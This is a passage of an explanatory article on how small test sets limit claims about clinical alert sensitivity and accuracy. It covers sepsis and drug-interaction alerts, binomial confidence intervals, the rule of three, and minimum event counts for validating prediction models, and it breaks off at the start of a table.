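# Evaluating clinical decision-support alerts from small test sets: how few test cases limit claims of accuracy and sensitivity

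## Clinical alerts and how their accuracy is measured

Clinical decision support is hospital software that applies medical knowledge to a patient's record and shows the result to the people treating that patient. Much of its output consists of alerts, which warn of a danger to a particular patient, such as an interaction between two prescribed drugs or the possible onset of sepsis, a disordered response to infection that damages the organs and can kill. Vendors and hospitals support these alerts with percentages from tests on patient records, but the percentages are often based on fewer patients than they appear to be, because most of the dangers are rare. The arithmetic of these tests is not in dispute, but people disagree about how much a hospital may claim, or do, based on a small test.

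### Rules, scores and language models

A drug-interaction alert usually comes from a fixed rule. When a doctor prescribes ibuprofen for a patient who already takes the blood thinner warfarin, the software finds the pair in a table of known interactions and warns about bleeding before the order goes through. In its basic form the rule depends only on the pair, so the warning is the same whether the patient will take ibuprofen once or for a month.

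The Epic Sepsis Model, built by the American hospital-records company Epic Systems, computes a risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes, and an alert fires when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. A lower threshold detects more patients with sepsis but also sets off more alerts for patients without it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the model on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. One health system needed a threshold of 14 to detect 60% of sepsis cases, while another needed a threshold of 37.

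More recent alerts also use clinicians' notes. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, describe COMPOSER-LLM, which adds a language model to an older sepsis score that runs from 0 to 1. The alert always fires when the score is above 0.75. When the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, where the diagnosis is most uncertain, the language model searches the notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, and a separate calculator ranks the possible diagnoses. The alert then fires only if severe sepsis is among the top five diagnoses and the language model has also found a suspected bacterial infection.

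How an alert works hardly matters for testing it. The result for each patient depends on whether the alert fired and whether the patient had the event, meaning the condition or danger that the alert is meant to detect.

### Four counts and the measures made from them

Researchers decide which patients had the event by using a method called the reference standard. For sepsis, which no single laboratory test can settle, this is usually a checklist. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic if a body-fluid culture and repeated antibiotics pointed to a suspected infection and a standard organ-failure score rose by at least two points around the same time. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the same Epic model in three hospitals around Boston but used a quick bedside version of the organ-failure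 score. Both teams call their definition Sepsis-3, though some patients would presumably be septic under one checklist and not the other. An alert counted as false may also be wrong only according to the checklist. When two clinicians reviewed the charts of 50 patients with false alerts from COMPOSER-LLM, they agreed that 31 of the patients had already given grounds to suspect a bacterial infection.

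Comparing the alert with the reference standard puts each case in one of four cells: true positive, false positive, false negative or true negative. For example, suppose a ward has 10,000 hospital stays, and an event occurs in 1% of them. The alert fires in 80% of the stays with an event and does not fire in 95% of the stays without one.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fired | 80 | 495 | 575 |
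| Alert silent | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

All the usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | What it is a share of | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Event rate (prevalence) | Stays that included the event | 100 of 10,000, or 1% |
| Sensitivity | Events for which the alert fired | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| Specificity | Stays without the event in which the alert stayed silent | 9,405 of 9,900, or 95% |
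| Positive predictive value | Fired alerts that were right | 80 of 575, or 13.9% |
| Negative predictive value | Silent stays that were rightly silent | 9,405 of 9,425, or 99.8% |
| Accuracy | All stays that the software classified correctly | 9,485 of 10,000, or 94.85% |

The ward measures accuracy per hospital stay, but a score that changes every 15 minutes can be wrong many times within one stay. Tuttle and colleagues found that 14.5% of alerts were right when counted per stay, or six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked, for each hour of a stay, whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, about 4% were right, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The software and patients were the same in both counts, so a predictive value is nearly impossible to interpret without knowing whether it was calculated per stay or per hour.

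### Why accuracy fails for rare events

An alert with an accuracy of 94.85% is less accurate than software that never fires, which would score 99% on this ward. That software would be correct for the 9,900 stays without an event but would miss all 100 patients the alert is meant to detect.

The reason is that accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = sensitivity × event rate + specificity × (1 − event rate)

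With an event rate of 1%, sensitivity has only 1% of the weight in accuracy. If the alert caught 40 events instead of 80, accuracy would fall only from 94.85% to 94.45%. Negative predictive value can also stay high when an alert misses many events, if events are rare. Tuttle and colleagues report a negative predictive value of 98.5% for the Epic model, but at their event rate of 3.3%, an alert that never fired would have achieved 96.7%.

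Positive predictive value does respond to rarity, and steeply:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × event rate) ÷ [sensitivity × event rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − event rate)]

If the ward's event rate were 18.4% and the alert's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, its positive predictive value would rise from 13.9% to 78%. In the live test of COMPOSER-LLM, 18.4% of patients had sepsis and 58.2% of alerts were right. In the cohort of Wong and colleagues, 3.3% of encounters involved sepsis and between 13% and 26% of alerts were right, depending on the health system. Comparing these alert results therefore partly compares two populations. The language model probably did help, since only 25.1% of alerts were right when the older score was used alone on the same patients as COMPOSER-LLM.

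Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, made this argument about scores that flag deteriorating patients. Researchers mostly ranked such scores by the C-statistic, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a patient who deteriorates gets a higher score than one who does not, and it does not depend on the event rate. Romero-Brufau and colleagues put deterioration at about two cases per 100 patient-days. At that rate, with a sensitivity of 99%, a drop in specificity from 99% to 96% cuts the positive predictive value from about two-thirds to one-third.

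They also compared two invented scores. The first had a C-statistic of 0.93, and at a sensitivity of 85% it would produce 16 alerts a day for every 100 patients, one in nine of them correct. The second had a C-statistic of 0.88, and at a sensitivity of 70% it would produce six alerts a day, one in three of them correct. A ward could sensibly prefer the second score despite its lower C-statistic. They advised reporting sensitivity together with the positive predictive value or the expected number of alerts. They did not insist on a high predictive value, because an alert that is wrong more often than right can still be worth having if checking a patient takes a moment and missing the event may be fatal.

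Raising the alert threshold helps only up to a point. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the positive predictive value of an updated sepsis model never passed 50%, even at scores that few patients reached.

### False alerts and alert fatigue

Clinicians on the imaginary ward would see about six false alerts for every true one. Real medication alerts have generally done somewhat better. *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* (Carli, Fahrni and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 17 studies of alerts that appear while a doctor is ordering treatment. Positive predictive values ranged from 8% to 83%, with most between 20% and 40%, and alerts that took account of laboratory results or other illnesses did best. Very few papers gave enough information to calculate a predictive value.

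Clinicians override, or dismiss, most drug-interaction alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled the published studies and found an override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The worry is that clinicians who are used to dismissing false alerts will also dismiss a true one, which is what "alert fatigue" usually means. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, who described more than one form of it. Sometimes they did not notice an alert, sometimes they skimmed it, and sometimes understanding it took more effort than they could spare.

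However, an override is weak evidence of alert fatigue. Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, studied more than 16,000 interaction alerts, of which clinicians overrode nearly 96%. On chart review, 45.4% of those overrides were appropriate. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition of alert fatigue. They suggest looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from a known baseline, but few hospitals are likely to have that baseline on file.

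Clinicians also don't always follow relevant alerts. In a 2026 trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs behind a language model's "red" alerts and rated about 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of those encounters.

How often an alert counts as false also depends on which event it is judged against. Baysari, Li and colleagues, in *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, examined over 2,000 patient charts from five Australian hospitals and found 37,229 potential drug interactions, of which 200 harmed a patient. A rule that fired on every potential interaction would be right every time if the event were "these two drugs interact", but about once in 200 times if the event were harm. Two of the hospitals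 introduced interaction alerts and three did not, and the alerts did not significantly change clinically relevant interactions or harm.

### Sensitivity comes from the events alone

A panel that reviews only fired alerts, as in the primary-care trial, can estimate how often the alerts are right but not their sensitivity, because the missed events are all among patients for whom no alert fired. Sensitivity is calculated from all the patients who had the event and no one else, so the 9,900 ward stays without an event do not affect the figure of 80%.

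If a hospital tests the alert on 1,000 stays and the event rate is 1%, it tests sensitivity on only about 10 patients, though by chance the number could be 5 or 15. With 10, each patient accounts for ten percentage points, so one more missed event would lower a measured sensitivity of 80% to 70%, and one fewer would raise it to 90%. The same test gives a much more precise estimate of specificity, which is based on the other 990 stays. It would be true to call the alert "validated on 1,000 patients", but that figure is a hundred times the number of patients used to measure sensitivity.

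Large studies have the same limit when researchers divide them into subgroups. Tuttle and colleagues studied 31,951 hospital stays. Patients under 34 accounted for 7,647 of these stays but only 54 cases of sepsis. The model flagged 19 of the 54, a sensitivity of 35.2%, compared with 62% for all patients.

A confidence interval is a range around such a figure that shows how far chance alone could have moved it. If researchers repeated the study many times on new patients and computed a 95% interval each time, at least about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For 19 of 54, the interval runs from about 23% to 49%, and for the full set of 1,049 sepsis cases it runs from 59% to 65%. Some methods of calculating the interval work poorly with small numbers. Carli and colleagues reproduce an interval of 62% to 104% for the positive predictive value of an alert based on falling blood-platelet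 counts, although the share of alerts that are correct cannot exceed 100%.

The interval accounts only for chance variation. It does not widen when the reference standard is faulty or when the test hospital differs from the one that wants to use the alert. Wong and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 13% (interval 13% to 14%) at the University of Michigan and 26% (25% to 27%) at Oregon Health & Science University. Both estimates are precise, but each would have been a poor guide to the alert's performance at the other hospital.

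Hospitals have to decide whether to switch on a sepsis alert, though few have thousands of sepsis cases to test it on. Many statisticians would require a minimum number of sepsis cases in the test before anyone claims a sensitivity or shows the alert to clinicians. Under decision theory, the hospital should choose the option with the higher expected benefit on present evidence, however wide the interval around the sensitivity estimate. Testers can also get around the shortage by selecting records of sepsis cases or writing fictional ones. Some would start with a small test and a limited launch, then monitor the alert closely to find what the test was too small to show.

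## What a result on a few cases can establish

An alert that catches all ten sepsis patients in a test may still miss one in five after it goes live. Any test result depends partly on luck, because a different ten patients could have given a different score. The binomial distribution shows how much a score is likely to vary by chance.

### How often a mediocre alert gets a perfect score

Let p be the true sensitivity of an alert, the share of events it would catch over a very long run. Assume that it has the same chance p of catching every event, and that one result has no influence on the next. (Patients from the same ward often break the second assumption, which can make ten of them worth fewer than ten.) The chance of catching exactly x events out of n is then

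chance of x out of n = n! ÷ [x! × (n − x)!] × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

The last two factors give the chance of x hits and n − x misses in one particular order, and the factorials count the possible orders. A perfect score can happen in only one order, so its chance is pⁿ. An alert with a true sensitivity of 80% therefore catches 5 of 5 events 33% of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.328) and 10 of 10 events 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ = 0.107). With ten events, it would catch 9 about 27% of the time, 8 about 30%, 7 about 20%, and 6 or fewer about 12%.

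A hospital, by contrast, knows the score and wants to know p. It can start by calculating how likely a perfect score would be for alerts of different quality.

| True sensitivity | Chance of 5 of 5 | Chance of 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

After a score of 10 of 10, a true sensitivity of 50% is hard to believe, but 80% is still quite possible. The chances fall gradually down the column with no natural cutoff, so statisticians set one by convention, usually by using a 95% confidence interval.

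Comparing two alerts on so few events is harder still. Suppose one alert scores 10 of 10 and another scores 8 of 10 on ten different patients. If the alerts were equally good and missed two of the 20 patients between them, the same alert would miss both 47% of the time, so this result gives almost no reason to prefer the one with the perfect score.

### The textbook interval and where it breaks

Most introductory textbooks teach the Wald interval. Write s for the measured sensitivity, x ÷ n. Over repeated tests s varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). Since nobody knows p, the Wald formula puts s in its place. It then goes 1.96 standard deviations in each direction, which would cover 95% of a bell curve:

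Wald interval = s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) ÷ n)

The Wald interval works well with large counts. If an alert stays silent in 941 of 990 stays without the event, the Wald interval for its specificity runs from 93.7% to 96.4%, and better methods give limits within a fraction of a percentage point of these.

The Wald formula does not work with ten events. For 8 of 10, it gives an interval of 55% to 105%, which extends above the maximum possible value of 100%. The interval of 62% to 104% that Carli and colleagues reproduce for their blood-platelet alert probably comes from the same formula, which gives those limits for 10 correct alerts out of 12.

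A perfect score gives a more misleading interval. When s is 1, the term s(1 − s) is zero, so the interval for 10 of 10 runs from 100% to 100%. Taken literally, this would mean that ten patients had proved the alert never misses. Readers can see that a limit of 105% is impossible, but they may mistake a zero-width interval for great precision.

If an alert's true sensitivity is 95%, about 60% of tests on ten cases that should trigger it will produce a perfect score, and the Wald interval from a perfect score excludes the true value. Across all possible scores, the nominal 95% Wald interval contains the true sensitivity only about 40% of the time.

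### Three intervals for small numbers

The American statistician Edwin Wilson published a repair in 1927. Wilson stopped putting s in the place of p. For every candidate value of p, the method asks whether s lies within 1.96 standard deviations of that value, using the standard deviation that belongs to it. The interval consists of all the candidates that pass. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z = 1.96, gives

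Wilson interval = [s + z² ÷ (2n) ± z × √(s(1 − s) ÷ n + z² ÷ (4n²))] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

The limits never go below 0% or above 100%. For a perfect score, the lower limit simplifies to n ÷ (n + z²). For 10 of 10, that is 10 ÷ 13.84, or 72%.

*Beyond Anatomy* (Madani, Khan and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to software that classifies brain scans of people with and without autism. The software had a reported accuracy of 95% on 60 test subjects. If that means it classified 57 of 60 correctly, the Wilson interval runs from 86.3% to 98.3%, so even 60 subjects are too few to establish that its true accuracy is 95%. One more error would have cut the measured accuracy to 93.3%.

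Clopper and Pearson took a different route in 1934 and did without the bell curve altogether. Their lower limit, L, is the true sensitivity at which a score as good as the observed one, or better, would occur 2.5% of the time. Their upper limit, U, is the true sensitivity at which a score as bad, or worse, would occur 2.5% of the time. Because both limits come straight from the binomial formula, statisticians call the result the exact interval:

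- L is the 2.5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1
- U is the 97.5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x

The beta distribution is a family of curves between 0 and 1, and any spreadsheet can compute its percentiles. In Excel, BETA.INV(0.025, 8, 3) returns the lower limit for 8 of 10, which is 0.444. The lower limit L for a perfect score on n cases can be calculated directly. If the true rate were L, the chance of a perfect score would be Lⁿ, and setting Lⁿ = 0.025 gives L = 0.025^(1/n). The upper limit is 100%.

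The Jeffreys interval, named after the mathematician Harold Jeffreys, is Bayesian, so it starts from an assumption about p made before the test. The assumption here is deliberately weak. Its limits are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a beta distribution with parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½. By convention the upper limit is 100% when the score is perfect.

All three methods give a sensible answer for ten events, but their answers differ.

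| Method | Interval for 8 of 10 | Interval for 10 of 10 | Chance of 10 of 10 if the true sensitivity were at the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 55% to 105% | 100% to 100% | 100% |
| Jeffreys | 50% to 96% | 78% to 100% | about 9% |
| Wilson | 49% to 94% | 72% to 100% | 4% |
| Exact | 44% to 97% | 69% to 100% | 2.5% |

The intervals differ because the methods are designed to meet different standards. The exact interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. Because scores are whole numbers, the method cannot keep this rate at exactly 95%, so the interval is usually wider than necessary. Wilson and Jeffreys intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time on average, but less often for some true values.

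The Wilson interval is reasonable for giving a fair description of a result. The exact lower limit is better for claiming that an alert's sensitivity is at least a given value, because its guarantee holds whatever the true sensitivity is.

### What the limits are for common scores

A perfect score on a handful of events supports a modest claim.

| Perfect score | Exact lower limit | Wilson lower limit | Jeffreys lower limit |
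|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 47.8% | 56.6% | 62.1% |
| 10 of 10 | 69.2% | 72.2% | 78.3% |
| 20 of 20 | 83.2% | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| 30 of 30 | 88.4% | 88.6% | 92.0% |
| 100 of 100 | 96.4% | 96.3% | 97.5% |

When an alert catches 5 of 5 events, the exact confidence interval still includes sensitivities below 50%. With 30 events, the exact and Wilson limits are nearly the same, so the choice between them matters only for very small tests. Ten events are too few to support a claim of 90% sensitivity, whichever formula is used.

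Imperfect scores leave even more room. Each of the following results is a measured sensitivity of 80%.

| Score | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 28.4% to 99.5% |
| 8 of 10 | 44.4% to 97.5% |
| 16 of 20 | 56.3% to 94.3% |
| 24 of 30 | 61.4% to 92.3% |
| 80 of 100 | 70.8% to 87.3% |

A score of 4 of 5 is compatible with an alert that misses seven in ten events or almost none. Increasing the number of events from 10 to 100 narrows the confidence interval from 53 percentage points to about 17. The interval is still about a third as wide because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of events.

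In *Considering Sensitivity and Positive Predictive Value*, Nebeker, Stoddard and Rosen examined "triggers", software that searches records for signs that treatment has harmed a patient. They warned about wide intervals for rare events, but judged that a random sample of 500 patients could be somewhat informative about sensitivity at an event rate of 2%. Such a sample contains about ten events, so the interval for sensitivity could run from 44% to 97%, which is too wide to be very informative.

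### How the intervals perform in simulated tests

In theory, the Wald interval fails and the other three work. Two 2026 studies tested this by simulation, in which researchers set the true value and count how often an interval contains it.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran such simulations to choose the default methods for evalstats, a free package for analysing small tests of AI systems. For results that are either right or wrong, Arawjo ran 2,000 simulations for each combination of 12 true success rates between 2% and 98% and test sizes from 15 to 100 cases. The comparison also covered the bootstrap, a popular method in machine learning. The bootstrap draws a new set of cases at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After thousands of rounds, the spread of the scores serves as the interval.

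| Method | Intervals containing the true rate, 15 cases | Same, in the worst combination of rate and size | Average width, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.6% | 90.8% | 21 points |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 89.0% | 20 points |
| Exact | 98.6% | 95.0% | 23 points |
| Wald | 69.1% | 16.6% | 18 points |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 16.6% | 18 points |

The bootstrap did no better than Wald, and for the same reason. If the alert caught all ten events, every resample of those events also contains ten hits, however many resamples are drawn, so the interval again runs from 100% to 100%. Even with 100 cases, the Wald and basic bootstrap intervals contained the true rate only about 91% of the time. Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 cases and makes Wilson the default.

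The package also reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. Arawjo describes this cut-off as only loosely informed by the simulations, which also covered comparisons between systems, where false positives are hard to control in tests that small. The cut-off is a cautious design choice. A hospital that entered its ten sepsis cases would get no interval from evalstats, although the exact binomial formula gives a valid interval for any number of cases.

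André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, began with real medical software. They took 19 trained models on each of 12 classification tasks, such as reading X-rays or photographs of skin, and fitted a smooth distribution to each model's outputs. They treated that distribution as the truth, drew 10,000 artificial test sets from it at each of several sizes, and calculated the intervals for each set. (They did the same for 12 tasks in which models outline organs or tumours.)

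For accuracy measured on ten cases, the Wilson interval typically contained the true value close to 95% of the time, compared with 91% for the most common form of the bootstrap. As in Arawjo's results, the Wald interval did poorly and the exact interval was wider than necessary. André and colleagues found that Wilson's advantage over the bootstrap mattered only below 25 cases, and they regard that form of the bootstrap as the most robust method across all the measures they studied.

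That conclusion is much milder than Arawjo's, most likely because Arawjo included success rates very close to 0% and 100%, where perfect scores are common. Alerts that hospitals would want to buy may well be in that range. If an alert has a true sensitivity of 95%, more than a quarter of tests with 25 events will produce a perfect score, and the bootstrap will give each an interval of zero width. For the sensitivity of a good alert, it is therefore safer to follow Arawjo's warning.

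A valid confidence interval can still be too wide to use. In André and colleagues' study, the typical interval for classification accuracy was about 50 percentage points wide with ten cases, and narrowing it to ten points typically took about 250 cases. For balanced accuracy, which gives the rare and common classes equal weight, the bootstrap interval needed about three times as many cases to become reliable as it did for ordinary accuracy. Most of the worst failures came from test sets in which one class was much rarer than the other, as it is in an ordinary sample of hospital patients.

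### The rule of three

When a test ends without a single miss, a shortcut gives the highest miss rate that the result still allows. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n events is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − m) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

For small m, ln(1 − m) is almost equal to −m, so

m ≈ 3 ÷ n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 paper. After 100 events without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. The approximation is good for large tests and slightly too high for small ones. For ten events without a miss, it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

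The rule uses a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the side that matters for safety, whereas a two-sided interval puts 2.5% on each side. If an alert detects 10 of 10 cases, the lower limit for its sensitivity is therefore 74% with the one-sided method and 69% with the two-sided exact interval. Both figures are correct, but a reader comparing two alerts needs to know which kind of limit each vendor used.

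The same arithmetic gives the number of events needed to demonstrate a high sensitivity. For the one-sided lower limit to reach 95%, the alert must catch 59 of 59 events, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5% and 0.95⁵⁸ is just over. A two-sided interval requires 72 of 72. If the alert misses one event, it must catch 92 of 93 to reach the same one-sided limit. For a one-sided limit of 99%, it must catch 299 of 299.

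### An advertised error rate of 1 in 100,000

Showing that an error rate is very low takes a large number of test cases. By the rule of three, showing that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without an error.

Pieces Technologies, a Texas company whose software uses generative AI to summarize patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff, advertised a rate of that size. The same statistics apply to errors in these summaries as to errors in alerts, because both can be counted. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company over its claim of a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000", a hallucination being a statement that the AI made up. The attorney general's investigation had found that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general,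 Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same number.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, according to Healthcare Dive. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for a test of the necessary size, but only those that somebody has checked against the patient's record count towards the 300,000. At five minutes each, checking that many would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one reviewer. If reviewers had instead checked 1,000 summaries and found no severe error, the result would support a claim that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the advertised rate.

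The definition of "severe" matters as much as the number of checks, since a narrow definition can make almost any error rate small. Fox reports in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* that the settlement requires Pieces, for five years, either to disclose how it defines and calculates such figures or to have an independent auditor assess them. If Pieces discloses this, a hospital could do the calculation itself.

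### Dosing alerts in a Rotterdam hospital

The Maasstad Hospital in Rotterdam built alerts for patients with obesity, who may need different doses of some drugs or a different drug. Every night the software checks each patient's prescriptions against their weight and height and alerts a pharmacist to any mismatch. Brand and Krens (2025) evaluated the alerts for seven drugs, with 1,218 alerts over 3,735 drug dispenses. They used Wilson intervals throughout.

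One of the drugs was dabigatran, a blood thinner that the hospital advises against for patients with a body mass index of 35 or more. The study included only 17 dabigatran prescriptions, for 13 patients. The alert caught 9 of 16 events, a sensitivity of 56.3% with an interval from 33.2% to 76.9%. It did not fire in either of the 2 cases without the event, a specificity of 100% with an interval from 34.2% to 100%.

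The specificity figure is close to worthless. With only two cases, even the choice of formula matters a great deal: the exact lower limit is 15.8%, less than half the Wilson limit of 34.2%. An alert with a true specificity of 34.2% would still get both cases right about 12% of the time. It is also unclear why the counts, 16 and 2, add up to one more than the number of prescriptions. One case would hardly matter in a large study, but here removing one of the missed events would raise the sensitivity from 56% to 60%.

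The sensitivity figure is more useful, because a small test can refute a claim of high sensitivity much more easily than it can support one. Sixteen events are too few to tell whether the alert catches 40% of events or 70%. But if its true sensitivity were 95%, it would catch 9 or fewer of the 16 in only about six tests in a million. The exact interval, from 30% to 80%, also rules out a sensitivity that high. Even ten events can be enough to refute a claim of 99% sensitivity, because an alert that sensitive would miss two or more of them in only about one test in 230.

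Brand and Krens then looked for the cause of the misses, which was probably more valuable than the percentage. Seven patients did not appear on the pharmacists' list because the hospital had paused their dabigatran during the admission, which is routine, and the software ignored paused prescriptions. These patients could have gone home and resumed a drug that no pharmacist had reviewed. The binomial formula assumes that misses are independent, but nearly all of these came from one gap in a rule, and a single patient with a paused prescription would have been enough to expose it.

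The results for dalteparin, another blood thinner, look far stronger. The alerts caught 1,086 of 1,086 events, with an interval from 99.6% to 100%. (For the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, with 65 of 65 events caught, the printed lower limit of 95.4% seems to be a slip, as the Wilson formula gives 94.4%.) Brand and Krens conclude that the system works as expected and identifies the patients whose treatment is inadequate. The dalteparin result shows that the software carried out its rules, but it cannot show that the rules were right, because the reference standard counted as events only the patients the rules were meant to find.

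The hospital wrote its dalteparin rule to detect underdosing. The researchers found 67 cases in which a patient was on too high a preventive dose and no alert fired. None of these cases counted as a miss, so the measured sensitivity stayed at 100%.

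## The case for requiring a minimum number of events

Richard Riley, Gary Collins, Kym Snell, Rebecca Whittle and their colleagues, most of them medical statisticians at British universities, think researchers should work out how many patients they need before starting an external validation of a clinical prediction model. External validation means testing a finished model on patients whose data its developers did not use. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that many published validations are too small to give reliable answers and can lead to misleading claims, especially when people ignore the uncertainty in the results.

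People often ignore the confidence interval, because a percentage is easy to repeat without it. Suppose five hospitals each test the same alert on ten events, and its true sensitivity is 80%. The chance that at least one hospital records a perfect score is 43%, and a vendor will want to quote that score. The hospitals would have done less harm by not testing at all. Testers also need to fix the minimum number of events in advance, because otherwise they can stop when the score looks good, or decide afterwards that whatever precision they got was enough.

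Riley and colleagues illustrate this with calibration, the agreement between the risks a model predicts and how often the event happens. If a well-calibrated model gives 200 patients a risk of 10%, about 20 of them should have the event. They simulated 100 validation studies of a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital. Each study had 100 patients and about 43 events, and they generated the outcomes so that the model's predictions were exactly right. Yet among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across the studies. At a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%. A researcher who had run only one of these studies could easily have reported that the model was poorly calibrated.

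### The rule of 100 events

For years the usual advice was to include at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) traces the rule to a textbook by Steyerberg and to simulation and resampling studies that three teams published between 2005 and 2016. Steyerberg suggested 100 of each for "reasonable power" and preferably more than 250. Two of the three teams recommended at least 200 of each for drawing a calibration curve, which plots observed risk against predicted risk.

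The rule has one real merit, which is that it counts events. A vendor who has "validated on 1,000 patients" with ten cases of sepsis plainly fails it. But 100 events still leave an interval of about 17 percentage points around a sensitivity of 80%, and Snell and colleagues found that the rule did worse for calibration. (Collins, who led one of the studies behind the rule, was a member of the team that tested it.)

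They measured calibration mainly by its slope, which comes from fitting this equation to the test patients:

log odds of the event = α + β × log odds predicted by the model

The slope, β, is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. If β were 0.5 and α were 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% would have the event 75% of the time, and patients with a predicted risk of 10% would have it 25% of the time.

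Snell and colleagues invented models with known properties and varied the event rate, the spread of the predicted risks and the expected number of events, from 50 to 800. For each combination, they simulated 500 validation studies and averaged the widths of the 95% intervals. With about 50 events, the average width for the slope was more than 0.5 in every scenario. When a model gave nearly all patients similar risks, it was more than 1 even with about 500 events. An interval from 0.5 to 1.5 is too wide to distinguish a well-calibrated model from the badly calibrated one just described.

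Snell and colleagues then took a published model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein, in a population where 22% of patients had one. With 100 events, they expected an interval only 0.09 wide for the C-statistic, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. They expected the interval for the calibration slope to be 0.46 wide, and doubling the events only narrowed it to 0.33. Narrowing it to 0.2 required 531 events among 2,430 patients. The number of events required for the same model and target width also depended on the population. In another population, where 13% of patients had a clot, it was 400 events among 3,156 patients.

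Real studies have had the same problem. Snell and colleagues cite a validation of a model for complications of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. The validation included more than 100 events (185), yet the interval for the model's calibration slope ran from 0.48 to 1.32.

These results show that 100 events can be far too few, and they don't justify using fewer. Snell and colleagues accept that a smaller number could be enough for someone who cares less about calibration, but they recommend assessing it in nearly every case.

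### Calculating the number for a particular model

In *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (2021), Riley, Debray and colleagues replaced the rule with four calculations: two for calibration, one for the C-statistic and one for net benefit, which is the rate of events caught minus a weighted rate of false alerts. For each measure, the tester states the expected value and how wide an interval would be acceptable. The largest of the four resulting sample sizes is the minimum for the test. The free software package pmvalsampsize does the arithmetic.

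All four rely on the standard error (SE), the standard deviation an estimate would have if researchers repeated the test many times. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide. The simplest calculation is for the observed/expected ratio, the number of events that happened divided by the number the model predicted:

N = (1 − event rate) ÷ (event rate × SE²)

N is the number of patients, and SE is the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio.

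The calculation for the calibration slope takes more work:

1. Simulate a large number of patients, say a million, whose predicted risks are spread as they would be in the test population.
2. For each patient, take the predicted risk p and its log odds L, and calculate p(1 − p), L × p(1 − p) and L² × p(1 − p).
3. Average each of the three over all the patients, and call the averages A, B and C.
4. If the model is well calibrated, N = A ÷ [SE² × (A × C − B²)].

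When events are rare, the required sample size is large because most patients have a very low risk, p. Their p(1 − p) is therefore also very small, and they add very little information.

Riley and colleagues calculated the sample size needed to test a model that predicts whether a mechanical heart valve will fail within about a year, where the event rate was 1.8%. Estimating the calibration slope with an interval 0.2 wide, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.051, requires 9,835 patients. The rounded values of A (0.0151), B (−0.0408) and C (0.1494) give about 9,800. The 2024 article reports the same calculation for the COVID-19 model, whose event rate was 43%.

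| Measure | Heart valve: target interval width | Heart valve: patients (events) | COVID-19: target interval width | COVID-19: patients (events) |
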